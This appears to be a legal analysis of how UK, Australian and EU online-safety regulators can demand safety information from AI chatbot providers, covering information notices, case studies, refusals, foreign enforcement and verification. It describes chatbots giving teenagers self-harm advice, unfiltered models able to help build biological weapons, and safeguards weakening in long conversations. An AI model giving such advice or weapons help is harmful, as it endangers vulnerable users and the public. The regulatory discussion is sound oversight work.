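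EU courts have interpreted "public security" broadly in other areas of law. In *Tsakouridis* (2010), a case about the free movement of EU citizens, the Court of Justice accepted that threats to essential public services and to the survival of the population may affect public security. A biological attack would clearly fit that description, and a cyberattack on hospitals might too. The Digital Services Act requires providers to consider how severe a risk is as well as how probable, and it covers risks from the way people use a service. Help with a weapon could therefore count as a public security risk even if only a few users asked for it.

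The main objection is that the Act lists public security in the same item as civic discourse and elections, which suggests that its drafters were thinking about material that affects society by spreading through a large service, such as disinformation during a riot. A chatbot that helps one person in private does not spread anything. OpenAI could also argue that the EU has a separate law for AI models, which the Commission should use instead.

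The Commission has the stronger argument on biology, mainly because it can rely on public health as well as public security. An engineered disease is a risk to public health on any ordinary reading. For cyberattacks it would have to rely on public security alone, and its case would be stronger if it asked about attacks on essential services rather than ordinary password theft. In either case, it would do best to ask about the model that the public can use.

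### Do terrorism offences help in the UK and Australia?

The UK Act defines illegal content in terms of criminal offences. Its list of terrorism offences appears to include section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to give instruction in making biological weapons. UK law also counts some politically motivated attacks on electronic systems as terrorism. A company might object that a model cannot commit an offence, much as X's witness argued in Australia. Section 192 of the Online Safety Act partly addresses this objection by basing the assessment on the conduct and mental state of the person who controls a bot.

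A more serious difficulty is that the duties on illegal content mostly concern what users encounter on a covered service. A capability test shows what a model could produce, possibly in a laboratory with its filters off, and users of the service may never have seen such an answer. Providers of user-to-user services have a further duty, closer to what capability tests measure, to manage the risk that people will use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence, such as a terrorism offence. If X offers a chatbot that can help plan an attack, Ofcom could argue that the model's test results are directly relevant to this risk.

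The search duties do not seem to have an equivalent. Ofcom would therefore have a better case for asking about biological weapons when a model is part of a social network than when a company offers the same model as a standalone assistant with web search. For a private assistant without search, Ofcom has no illegal-content duty to rely on.

The planned UK regulations could remove the need for Ofcom to show that one user might encounter what another had made, because the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport refers to the risk that a service "produces illegal content". If the regulations follow that wording, a test of whether the model gives weapons instructions would be direct evidence of the risk the provider had to assess. Tests for other kinds of hacking would remain more doubtful, because computer misuse does not appear to be one of the Act's priority offences.

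Australia probably has the clearest basis at present, because section 8A of the Expectations covers the use of AI to produce unlawful material. The examples of unlawful material in eSafety's guidance include material that advocates terrorism and material that instructs people in crime without justification. Australian classification law treats instruction on carrying out a terrorist act as a way of advocating it. Instructions for a biological weapon would fit both examples, and instructions for breaking into a company's network would fit the second. The section applies even if no other user sees the answer, so eSafety can also ask about standalone chatbots.

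A provider could object that the Expectations are about online safety, and that a disease outbreak is not an online harm. That objection might succeed if the regulator asked about the consequences of an attack, but it would be less convincing if the regulator asked how the provider stops its chatbot from writing instructions for one.

### What if nobody ran the test?

Even when a regulator can link the information it wants to a duty, the company may not have that information. This matters less the more work the regulator can require the company to do to produce it.

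All three regulators can make a company retrieve a figure it already has, at least through their stronger powers. If the company has to calculate the figure from its logs, Ofcom's power is the clearest, because section 100 covers information the recipient has to "obtain or generate". The Commission can rely on the *Qualcomm* ruling, and in Australia it depends on whether the provider is "capable" of producing the figure.

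Only the UK has a reasonably clear power to order a provider to run a new experiment. Under section 102 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can also require information "at specified intervals", so it could ask a provider to report the same measurement every three months. It would have to justify the burden each time, and its guidance says that it will consider the recipient's size, its resources and how robust the evidence needs to be. Ofcom could more easily justify demanding quarterly tests from X than from an app with seven employees.

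eSafety cannot order an experiment through a reporting notice, but it can ask whether the company has done one. A company that answers no may find the admission awkward, since the Australian codes and standards include requirements for regular testing with documented results, according to eSafety. If such a requirement applied to the service, the lack of a test could itself be a breach. eSafety could then seek a penalty, or a direction to comply with the code, and might obtain test results in future that way.

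The Commission probably cannot order an experiment either, but a designated provider must assess its risks diligently, and a provider that has never tested its chatbot will struggle to show that it has done so. The lack of testing could therefore help to prove a breach, much as the lack of a risk assessment could in the Commission's case over Grok.

Both approaches have limits when applied to dangerous-capability tests. These tests require specialists who can judge whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon, and a small company that pays to use another developer's model is unlikely to employ any. Requiring that company to run such a test would probably be disproportionate, so in practice a regulator would have to get the results from a developer that had already done the testing.

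### Case one: an integrated chatbot gives teenagers self-harm advice

Suppose a social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU has a built-in assistant. Teenagers sometimes tell it they want to hurt themselves, and it sometimes encourages them or gives practical advice. Most of these conversations are private. The assistant can search the web but usually doesn't. The network has run the assistant for a year, and its provider trained the model itself.

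The concern is realistic. In an eSafety survey, 20% of Australian children who had used an AI companion or assistant had asked it for advice about their mental health or well-being. About 3% of these users reported that it had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body.

A regulator might ask:

- **Complaints:** How many reports did you receive between January and June 2026 that the assistant had encouraged self-harm, and how many did you confirm?
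- **Accuracy:** What share of harmful replies about self-harm does your classifier miss, and how did you measure this?
- **New test:** Run the assistant on 1,000 messages typical of a distressed 14-year-old. How often does it give harmful advice?

In Australia, eSafety could lawfully ask the question about complaints. Besides section 8A, under the Expectations providers should take reasonable steps to keep children away from unsuitable material, which eSafety defined in the companion notices to include encouragement of suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. eSafety could also ask the accuracy question, but the provider could reply that it did not have the figure and was not capable of producing it. eSafety should therefore also ask for the underlying measurements, such as how many replies the provider's staff reviewed and how many of those the classifier had missed. It could not use a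 reporting notice to order the new test.

The Commission could ask about complaints and accuracy, because protecting minors and preventing serious harm to well-being are among the risks the provider must assess. It could do so even though the conversations were private, since the assistant is part of a designated service. Under Article 40, the Commission could also ask how the provider tested the assistant before launch. If the provider refused to run the new test, the Commission would have to seek access under Article 72 and have its own experts try the prompts.

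Ofcom has the best tool for this case, but may be unable to use it on the most important conversations. Under its guidance, Ofcom can specify a test set drawn from the service itself, including a representative sample of users from a particular group. It could require the provider to build the 1,000 prompts from the kinds of messages teenagers send and report only the totals. But the UK safety duties do not cover a private reply that the assistant wrote without searching the web, so the provider could argue that most of the test concerned unregulated content.

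Ofcom could respond by narrowing the test to replies that other users can see and answers that draw on a web search. To find out where the Act applies, it could also ask the provider to split its complaint figures between public replies, web-based answers and other private conversations. If one classifier checked every kind of reply, a test of it would be relevant to the regulated replies, so the requirement would probably survive a challenge. Ofcom would also learn a good deal about the other private conversations, even though it could not take action over them.

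### Case two: private tests show help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company trains a model and offers it as a standalone assistant with web search. The Commission has designated it, and the resulting duties have begun. Before launch, the company's red team found that the model without its filters could give a person with some scientific training substantial help in building a biological weapon. The company added a classifier and released the assistant without publishing the red team's results.

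A regulator might ask:

- **Safeguards:** What steps did you take between January and June 2026 to stop people using the assistant to obtain instructions for biological weapons, and how well did those steps work when you tested them?
- **Test results:** What did your tests show about the released model's ability to help with biological weapons, with and without the classifier?
- **Unreleased models:** Which of your unreleased models give similar help, and which members of staff can use them?

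None of the three regulators could compel an answer to the question about unreleased models. These models are not part of a service that the public can use, and staff access to them has no obvious connection to the Expectations, Ofcom's functions or the risks of the designated service. If the company planned to add one to the assistant the following month, the Commission could ask for the risk assessment of that change, but probably not for a list of employees with access to the model.

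eSafety could defend the question about safeguards as a question about section 8A. It could probably ask for the test results as well, provided that it worded the question as one about steps to prevent unlawful material and chose a reporting period that included the tests. The company would write its own summary, so eSafety might receive a sentence saying that the model had passed an internal review. To see the original results it would need an investigation, and for that it would need grounds to consider a possible breach of a code or standard. Evidence that the public assistant had actually given someone such instructions might be enough.

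The Commission could probably obtain the account of the safeguards and the test results on public health and public security grounds. The company would object most strongly to handing over results from tests run without the classifier, because the public never uses the model in that form. The Commission could reply that those results show what would happen if the classifier failed or a user bypassed it. A provider cannot properly assess that risk by looking only at the filtered version. The Commission should still be able to ask about the model that writes all the answers, even if the designation covers only web search.

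Ofcom would have much more trouble obtaining the test results. For a standalone assistant with search, Ofcom could ask how the company keeps weapons instructions on the web out of the assistant's answers. But the test results concern what the model can write from its training, which the search duties do not cover. Ofcom could argue that a model able to explain a dangerous web page is riskier than one that only links to it, but a court might consider the connection too remote.

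If a social network built the same model into its platform, Ofcom would be in a much stronger position. The network would have to manage the risk of people using it to facilitate terrorism, and Ofcom could ask the developer, as a person who appears to hold relevant information, for the test results. Ofcom could also order a new test, although someone would have to write the prompts and judge the answers. For a subject this dangerous, it would be sensible to use the developer's existing test set and appoint an outside specialist to assess the results.

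All of this assumes that the regulator knows what to ask for. None of the three laws generally requires a developer to report an alarming test result. The Commission might learn of one from the annual risk assessment, but a company that took a narrow view of public security could leave biology out. A sensible first request would therefore be for a list of the safety tests the company had run on the released model, with their dates and subjects but not their results. The list would take little work to produce, and the Commission could use it to check whether the company's assessment had omitted a serious risk. eSafety would have to limit the list to tests connected with the Expectations, and Ofcom to tests connected with its functions.

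## On what grounds can a company refuse, and can one abroad be made to answer?

A company can lawfully withhold confidential legal advice, and in the EU it does not have to admit that it broke the law. It can also object that a demand is disproportionate, or reply that it does not have the information, which is the answer a chatbot company is most likely to give. A company abroad with no local assets can in practice ignore the regulator, as the message board 4chan has done in Britain. Most large AI companies have too much business in Australia, Britain and the EU to do the same.

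### Legal advice and self-incrimination

All three jurisdictions protect communications with lawyers, but the EU's protection is narrower. Ofcom cannot demand legally privileged material. In Australia, the High Court held in *Daniels* (2002) that a statute removes the privilege only if it does so clearly. That case concerned the competition regulator's power to demand documents, which resembles eSafety's investigation powers. In EU competition cases, the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that the protection covers advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not from a company's own legal department. The same rule probably applies under the Digital Services Act. If so, a company could withhold its in-house lawyers' advice about a risky new feature from Ofcom and eSafety, but not from the Commission.

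An AI company might try to claim legal privilege over its red-teaming results by having lawyers commission the tests. This probably wouldn't work if engineers also used the results to decide whether the model was ready for release. The Australian telecoms company Optus claimed privilege over a report it had commissioned from Deloitte on a large data breach in 2022. The Federal Court rejected the claim, and Optus lost an appeal in 2024, because it could not show that it had commissioned the report mainly to get legal advice.

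The privilege against self-incrimination is a weaker ground for refusal. The High Court ruled in *Caltex* (1993) that Australian companies cannot claim it. An employee whom eSafety examines on oath might be able to. British companies can claim it in principle, but a statute can override it by compelling an answer and restricting how prosecutors use that answer, as the Online Safety Act seems to do.

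Under EU law, following *Orkem* (1989), another competition case, a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents even if they incriminate it, but the Commission cannot make it admit an infringement. The Commission could therefore ask X for the date it enabled Grok to edit photographs, who approved the change and what tests preceded it, but could not require X to state that it had failed to assess the risks properly.

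### Is the demand disproportionate?

The High Court in London considered this objection in October 2026, when Meta, TikTok and X challenged information notices that Ofcom had sent them in February. Ofcom wanted six kinds of information, including user numbers, figures on content moderation and the number of appeals by UK users. X called it "the most burdensome information request X has received from any regulator" and said it would cost millions of pounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

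The companies lost in the High Court. The judges wanted evidence of the extra work the notices would cause, beyond what the companies' existing duties already required. *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling* (Koopman, 2026) reports the judges as saying that a general assertion that Ofcom could have sent less burdensome notices "will not do".

The companies also argued that Ofcom was getting around the limits of the Act's separate scheme for transparency reports, which covers less information and could not have taken effect until June 2026. The court replied that the two powers have different purposes, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). Transparency reports are for publication, whereas Ofcom wanted this information for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it. TikTok added that Ofcom had wanted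 an in-house database since at least late 2024 and had found a legal reason for it afterwards. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have been keen to get the data, but found that it had consulted the companies with an open mind.

This ruling makes it easier for Ofcom to question chatbot providers before it suspects a breach, because the court accepted that Ofcom can gather information to help it decide what to do later. But nobody disputed that Ofcom could send notices to these three companies, so the judges did not have to consider a private chatbot outside the Act. The provider of such a chatbot could still argue that Ofcom had no relevant function to exercise. TikTok said it was considering the judgment, so it may appeal.

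After this ruling, a large AI developer would struggle to show that a test was too expensive, but a small companion-app company might succeed with evidence that the work would occupy two of its engineers for a month.

The Australian provisions on reporting notices do not appear to set a separate proportionality test, so a company there would do better to argue that a question has no link to the Expectations than that it is disproportionate. EU courts have struck down vague questionnaires but have seldom accepted that a request was too much work.

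### "We do not have that information"

The easiest answer for a chatbot company to give is that it doesn't have the figure requested. This doesn't require a lawsuit, it may well be true, and the regulator can't readily disprove it from outside. There is no sign that Chub AI got into legal trouble for giving eSafety this answer about its error rates. This answer is less effective in Britain, where Ofcom can order the company to generate the figure.

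Large developers measure much more than smaller ones, so they are more likely to dispute whether the law covers a regulator's question. OpenAI, for example, could do this in the EU over ChatGPT conversations that involve no web search.

An American company might also say that US law forbids it to answer. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain online services can disclose the contents of users' communications, and it has no general exception for foreign regulators. It is unsettled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. The objection would matter if a regulator wanted transcripts, but it would not justify withholding totals, test results or a risk assessment.

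### How the laws reach companies abroad

All three laws apply to foreign companies because of their local users. Australia's law has the widest reach, since it exempts a service only if no one in Australia can access any of its material. The UK Act requires a link with the country, such as a significant number of UK users, a UK target market, or a material risk of significant harm to people there. The Digital Services Act requires a substantial connection to the EU, which a website does not have merely because people there can open it. A small American companion app with a few hundred users in each place could fall under the Australian law but not the European one.

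X has objected that Australia's enforcement of its ban on accounts for under-16s undermines international law, according to iTnews' *Musk's X says Australia social media ban crackdown undermines international law*. International law does limit enforcement abroad. Australian officials could not, for example, search an office in California without American consent. But it generally allows a country to make rules for foreign businesses that serve people on its territory. A written demand for information about a service that Australians use seems to be permitted, although collecting a penalty in the United States would need the help of an American court.

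A regulator can easily enforce a fine against a company's local bank accounts, offices or income. If the company has none, the regulator may have to put pressure on other companies instead.

Ofcom has the most options. It can ask a court to order payment firms and advertising networks to stop working with a service, or to order internet providers and app stores to restrict access to it. Failing to answer an information notice can be grounds for such an application, but a court would probably want a stronger reason than one missing document.

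The other two regulators would find it harder to get a service blocked just for failing to answer. Australia's Federal Court can order a provider to stop offering a service, but only where there are repeated breaches of the rules on the worst online material and a significant risk to community safety. Ignoring a reporting notice does not seem to count as such a breach. In the EU, a national court can temporarily restrict access to a service if an infringement continues, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Failing to answer a regulator's questions would not normally meet that test, although the harm they concerned might.

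### 4chan and Kiwi Farms v Ofcom

4chan is an American message board that, by its own figures, has over 20 million visitors a month, about 7% of them in the UK. 4chan uses those figures to attract advertisers, and Ofcom relied on them in deciding that the Act applied to the site. On 14 April 2025, Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its written assessment of the risk of illegal content, according to extracts from the US judgment in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). Ofcom also asked for the company's worldwide revenue.

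4chan provided neither. Ofcom provisionally decided to fine the company in August 2025, and in October imposed a £20,000 fine plus daily penalties that eventually totalled £6,000. In March 2026 it added £450,000 for the lack of age checks, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the terms of service, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026). Less than 5% of the £546,000 total is for not answering Ofcom's questions.

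Ofcom had also demanded information from Kiwi Farms, another American forum. In August 2025 the companies behind the two sites sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They said they had no staff, operations or infrastructure outside the United States, and that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech under the First Amendment. They asked the court to declare Ofcom's orders void in the United States and forbid their enforcement there, as their lawyer explained in a blog post (Byrne 2025, *The Ofcom Files*).

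Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law generally gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity from lawsuits, and he found that Ofcom qualified. The forums had relied on an exception for commercial activity, but he decided that Ofcom was acting as a regulator, not as a business. He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

Ofcom gained little from the judgment, though. Contreras wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". If Ofcom came to the United States to collect its money, they could defend themselves there. He noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks do not bind other judges, but they give Ofcom little reason to try collecting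 through American courts.

The forums do not appear to have appealed. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money if foreign courts got in the way. She did not say that Ofcom was abandoning the case, and it can still seek to have 4chan blocked in Britain. On 20 October the forums' lawyer wrote that the dispute was over for practical purposes, in a post whose title, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, overstates what Dawes had said (Byrne, 2026).

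Other companies besides 4chan have not paid their fines. Dawes told the committee that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the Act since March 2025, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked UK users, and three were still running without changes. But Byrne says Ofcom has targeted about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them his clients. His count presumably covers only open refusals, but it suggests that defiance on principle is rare.

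### The US government's opposition

The Trump administration treats European and Australian online-safety rules partly as censorship of Americans and partly as a trade barrier. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreign officials whom it considered complicit in censoring Americans. In December it barred five people from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners, including the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many abusive images Grok had made. In August 2025 Trump also threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American technology companies.

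In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, asked eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant to testify about what he saw as a threat to Americans' speech. Two bills now before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom, according to Byrne, who supports them. If either became law, an AI company could respond to an information notice by suing the regulator in an American court.

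The regulators reply that they are applying their own countries' laws to services used there. eSafety has said that American companies can show Americans whatever they like. A reporting notice does leave them free to do so, but eSafety weakened its argument in 2024 when it tried to have footage of the Sydney stabbing hidden from users worldwide. The European Commission condemned the visa bans and said it would defend its right to make its own rules. Ofcom welcomed the dismissal of the 4chan case and maintains that the Act can apply to services based abroad.

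Most of the American complaints concern the removal of speech, which a regulator does not require when it asks how often a filter fails. But forced disclosure can also raise First Amendment problems. In 2024 a US appeals court sided with X Corp against a Californian law that made social networks report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court objected to making companies express opinions on controversial subjects. A demand for a classifier's error rate or the date of a safety test would be easier to defend, because these are facts.

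American pressure has not stopped enforcement. The Commission fined X in December 2025 and issued preliminary findings against Meta a year later, and Australia has passed a tougher law. It is harder to tell whether the pressure has led regulators to decide against sending particular demands.

### Leaving instead of answering

A company can also avoid a regulator by blocking users in the regulator's country. This suits small companies with few local customers, such as Chub AI, which left Australia before it received its notice. Blocking costs them little, and they avoid the expense of age checks and risk assessments as well as having to answer the regulator's questions.

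When a company withdraws from a country, fewer people there use its service, which may be what the regulator wanted, but some will return through a VPN. The regulator also loses much of its leverage to find out what went wrong. Chub AI answered eSafety even after leaving Australia, but a company that doesn't plan to return has little reason to do the same.

Large companies are more likely to withhold one feature than to leave a market. Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plans for training on users' posts, but it kept Facebook and Instagram running. An AI company that disliked the EU's duty to assess new features before launch could likewise release an image generator elsewhere first. ChatGPT has so many EU users that OpenAI would lose far more by leaving than by answering an information request.

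### Which AI companies are likely to answer?

| Company | Local ties | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta and Microsoft | Large offices and sales in all three jurisdictions | Would answer, but might go to court over the scope |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Offices in London and Dublin, many paying customers | Would answer, but might dispute which functions are covered |
| xAI | Shares an owner with X, which has an Irish company | Would probably answer, perhaps late or incompletely |
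| Character.AI, Chai and Nomi | Local users, but little other known presence | Have answered eSafety, but could leave if the demands grew |
| DeepSeek | Local users of a Chinese company's app | Might not answer |

xAI's owner has more to lose than xAI itself. SpaceX sells Starlink satellite internet in Britain, Australia and much of the EU, so it has local income and needs permission from national authorities to use radio frequencies. This matters because Ofcom can sometimes hold a parent company liable. X's long fight over an Australian notice also suggests that the group is likelier to delay than to refuse outright.

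The companion apps are harder to predict. They have few local assets for a regulator to seize, but they need app stores and payment firms to reach customers and collect subscriptions. Apple, Google and the big card companies do substantial business in all three jurisdictions and are unlikely to defy a court order to protect a small app. 4chan is less exposed to this pressure because people can use it for free in a web browser.

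DeepSeek has already refused one European regulator. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Data protection law allowed the authority to act within days. The Commission could not move as quickly under the Digital Services Act, and it would have to designate DeepSeek before supervising it directly.

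## How can a regulator check the answers, and who gets to see them?

A regulator can compare a company's answers with its original records, appoint experts to examine its systems, or test the chatbot itself. Yet the companies themselves revealed two of the best-known errors. The public sees little of what regulators receive. eSafety publishes summaries, while Ofcom and the Commission must keep much of the information secret.

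### Why an honest figure can mislead

Suppose a provider reports that its chatbot gave harmful advice in reply to 2% of test messages from distressed users. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe reply once and a dangerous one the next time. If every message has a 2% chance of a harmful reply, a tester who sends each message once will record a failure rate of about 2%. A tester who sends each message to the same model 50 times, and counts the message as a failure if any reply is harmful, will record about 64%, which is also accurate.

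Small tests also miss rare failures. If a company sends 1,000 messages and gets no harmful replies, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. On a service that receives a million such messages a month, that rate would mean about 3,000 harmful replies.

The company also chooses the test messages and decides what counts as harmful. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a test that uses only single messages could make a chatbot look safer than it is. The company's answer to the regulator may also soon be out of date, because the company can change a filter or system prompt without changing the model's version number. A regulator should therefore ask for the date and settings of each test, the number of attempts per message, and the chatbot's replies.

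The Parliament of Australia's September draft of the new law would let eSafety set the benchmarks that providers use in their risk assessments, which may reduce providers' freedom to choose their own. Providers would also have to record how well they expect each safety measure to work, and why. eSafety could later compare those predictions with the results.

### TikTok's wrong figures

In 2023 Ofcom was preparing a child safety report under video-sharing platform rules that predate the Online Safety Act. It asked TikTok how many people used Family Pairing, the app's parental controls, and TikTok answered on 4 September. On 1 December TikTok told Ofcom that the figures were wrong, according to Ofcom's *TikTok fined £1.875m for providing inaccurate data on safety controls* (2024). TikTok had known about the problem for more than three weeks, and knew that Ofcom was about to publish. Ofcom had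 to remove details of the controls' effectiveness from its report. It did not get accurate figures until 28 March 2024, and those were incomplete.

Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million, reduced from £2.5 million by a 25% discount for settling. It faulted TikTok for checking the data poorly and correcting it slowly, but gave the company significant credit for reporting the error. The mistake had made TikTok look worse. The company told the news agency AFP that its figure "considerably" understated how many people used the controls, according to The News' *UK fines TikTok over safety data reporting*.

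A large company can miscount the users of one feature, and a chatbot's error rate is probably even less reliable because it depends on people's judgement of thousands of replies. Ofcom learned of the mistake from TikTok itself, just as eSafety learned from Google that the published figure for terrorist material from Gemini was too broad.

A regulator can also catch a false answer when the company's later conduct contradicts it. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under merger law, after finding that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible. A chatbot provider could contradict itself in the same way by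 telling a regulator that it cannot measure a failure rate, then publishing one when it launches its next model.

Ofcom did not have to prove that TikTok meant to mislead it. But the heavier criminal penalties for false answers, which in Britain include prison, generally require evidence of what someone knew. That evidence is likely to be in the company's internal messages.

### Ways to check

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
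|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Gaps and contradictions | The company still writes the answers |
| Underlying documents | Whether a summary matches the original results | They cover only the tests the company ran |
| Independent audit | Whether records support the company's claims | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Skilled person's report | Technical problems that the regulator's staff might miss | Slow and expensive |
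| Live test access | How the system behaves with known settings | The test version may differ from the public one |
| Testing from outside | What ordinary users get | The tester cannot see logs or filters |

All three regulators can ask follow-up questions and try a public chatbot themselves. Only EU law requires an annual audit. The auditors must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, and their fee cannot depend on the result.

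The methods work best together. Ofcom could ask a provider for all the replies from a 1,000-message test, grade 50 of them itself, and then watch an employee rerun the messages that produced them. If Ofcom also sent those messages from ordinary accounts and got noticeably worse replies, the provider would have to explain the difference.

eSafety has already checked X's assurances from outside. X told the regulator in November 2025 that child safety was a priority. In its letter of 8 January, the eSafety Commissioner (2026) replied that its own searches were still finding child sexual exploitation material, advertised through combinations of innocent-looking hashtags. It could also see that X's action against bot accounts in October had affected some of the terms that offenders used, but had not stopped the material from spreading. It would be harder to check a chatbot's private conversations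 this way, because the regulator has to start each conversation itself.

A tester who gets an image generator to make a child abuse image may have committed a crime. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised testers, including child-protection organisations, lawfully check whether models can produce such images.

The Australian bill also deals with "sock puppet identities", presumably invented accounts that would let a tester see how a service treats, for example, a 14-year-old. The Parliament of Australia's Senate committee report discusses them under research and data access. A planned power to require audits may have been dropped. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* included ad hoc audits of certain services among the reforms, but the committee's outline of the bill has no separate heading for them.

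### The eSafety Commissioner's call for direct examination

Julie Inman Grant said in her November 2026 anniversary statement that company assurances are not enough to prove that safeguards work. She called for regulators to have technical skills as well as stronger powers. Telecompaper reports that she thinks regulators need to see more of the underlying systems and processes, and of the outcomes these produce.

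She had been frustrated with written answers for some time. In 2023 she called compelling transparency "a very labour-intensive process", according to iTnews' *Transparency is uncomfortable for big tech companies*. She also complained about getting no answer to a question that any company with a payroll system could answer.

The draft law would probably meet only part of her request. It would let eSafety obtain documents and sworn answers, but does not seem to give its staff a clear right to run tests on a company's own systems. Legislation also cannot supply the skilled staff a regulator would need to judge, for example, 50,000 red-teaming transcripts, and AI companies are competing to hire the same people.

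### What the public gets to see

eSafety publishes the most. Bad publicity is one of the few ways it can press a company to meet the Expectations, and its reports name companies. In her *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Inman Grant said that one report showed eight technology giants "continually failing" to stop offenders from using their services for child sexual exploitation and extortion. The July 2026 report identified significant gaps at Apple, Meta and Google, among others, according to Stanciuc.

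Under the draft of the new Australian law, eSafety could publish a company's whole report or a summary, but would have to leave out anything that could reasonably be expected to lead to a claim for breach of confidence. A company might use that limit to keep its classifier's error rate from being published. But eSafety could also order a whole class of providers to publish information, including their risk assessments, on their own websites.

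Ofcom can disclose much less. On 7 January 2026 somebody asked it for records of its urgent contact with X about Grok, and asked whether X had submitted its risk assessment for illegal content. Ofcom refused both requests on 4 February (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 bars it from disclosing what it learns about a particular business through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or an exception applies. The resulting exemption from freedom of information law is absolute, so Ofcom did not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. It did confirm that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI.

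Another requester had asked for all of Ofcom's records since 1 December 2025 on Grok, X and their compliance with the law. Ofcom refused because of the cost in a reply of 2 February, also titled *Freedom of Information request* (2026). About 20 people in seven areas of its work would have had to search their files, which would have exceeded the legal limit of 18 hours, or £450. Ofcom suggested asking only for its communications or meetings with the companies, but section 393 would probably block much of that too.

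In the EU, Article 84 of the Digital Services Act forbids the Commission from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy. In *Bank Austria* (2006), a competition case, the General Court set three conditions for this protection. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake must deserve protection. A chatbot's filter settings would probably qualify, but an embarrassing failure rate might not, because a company's wish to hide wrongdoing does not normally deserve protection. The Commission must publish its main decisions under the Act, but can remove confidential passages. It can also refuse requests for documents to protect an investigation.

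### Why the court sealed X's answers

The public can normally inspect a statement of agreed facts in an Australian federal case. In the penalty case over the 2023 notice, X Corp asked the court to withhold two annexes containing its answers. eSafety did not oppose the request, and Justice Wheelahan granted it in May 2026.

According to the Federal Court of Australia, the answers describe in detail how X detects and prevents child sexual exploitation material. The judge thought offenders might use the answers to understand and get around those systems, which would defeat the purpose of the Online Safety Act. He also noted that X had provided the answers in confidence and under threat of a penalty.

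This reasoning is persuasive for a list of blocked search terms or the score at which a classifier blocks an image. It is much weaker for staff numbers or an overall error rate, which would not tell an offender how to avoid detection. But the order covers both annexes in full. It was unopposed, so nobody argued for releasing the harmless parts.

The order restricts inspection of the court file but does not prevent government officers from disclosing the information as part of their duties. eSafety had already published some of it in October 2023, including X's admission that the share of child exploitation material it detected proactively had fallen from 90% to 75% after Elon Musk bought the company. An AI company could likewise publish its classifier's overall error rate while keeping the prompts that evade it secret.

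### What regulators tell each other

eSafety and Ofcom belong to the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, whose members published a joint statement on coordination in 2024. In eSafety Commissioner's *New cross-border roadmap to regulate online harms* (2024), Inman Grant explained that they are national bodies dealing mainly with companies based abroad.

Emails from January 2026 show the regulators sharing information at short notice. Early on 9 January, Australian time, Ofcom asked eSafety for any "high-level insight" it could share that day. It wanted to know whether Grok had made abusive images that were on X, how xAI tried to prevent them, and whether X removed them quickly. Ofcom was due to decide its next steps the following Monday, and it opened its investigation that day. Inman Grant replied within two hours and suggested they "compare notes". One of her colleagues then told Ofcom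 about eSafety's October investigation and X's legal challenges, according to the eSafety Commissioner. eSafety was probably sharing its own observations rather than X's answers to its latest questions, since X still had a week to reply to eSafety's letter on child exploitation material.

Ofcom said it might send a more formal request later. Australia's Act appears to let eSafety give information to overseas online-safety authorities if this would help them do their work. Section 114 of the UK Online Safety Act lets Ofcom share information with foreign regulators on a list set by ministers, and the list includes eSafety and the European Commission. The Commission signed cooperation arrangements with Ofcom and eSafety in 2024, but these cannot override its duty of professional secrecy.

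### AI safety institutes and outside researchers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could probably receive some of Ofcom's material. One exception in section 393 allows disclosures that help Ofcom carry out its own functions. Ofcom could ask the Institute whether a chatbot's answer about pathogens was dangerous, but would find it harder to justify handing over test results for the Institute's own research. Ofcom could also share material if the company consented.

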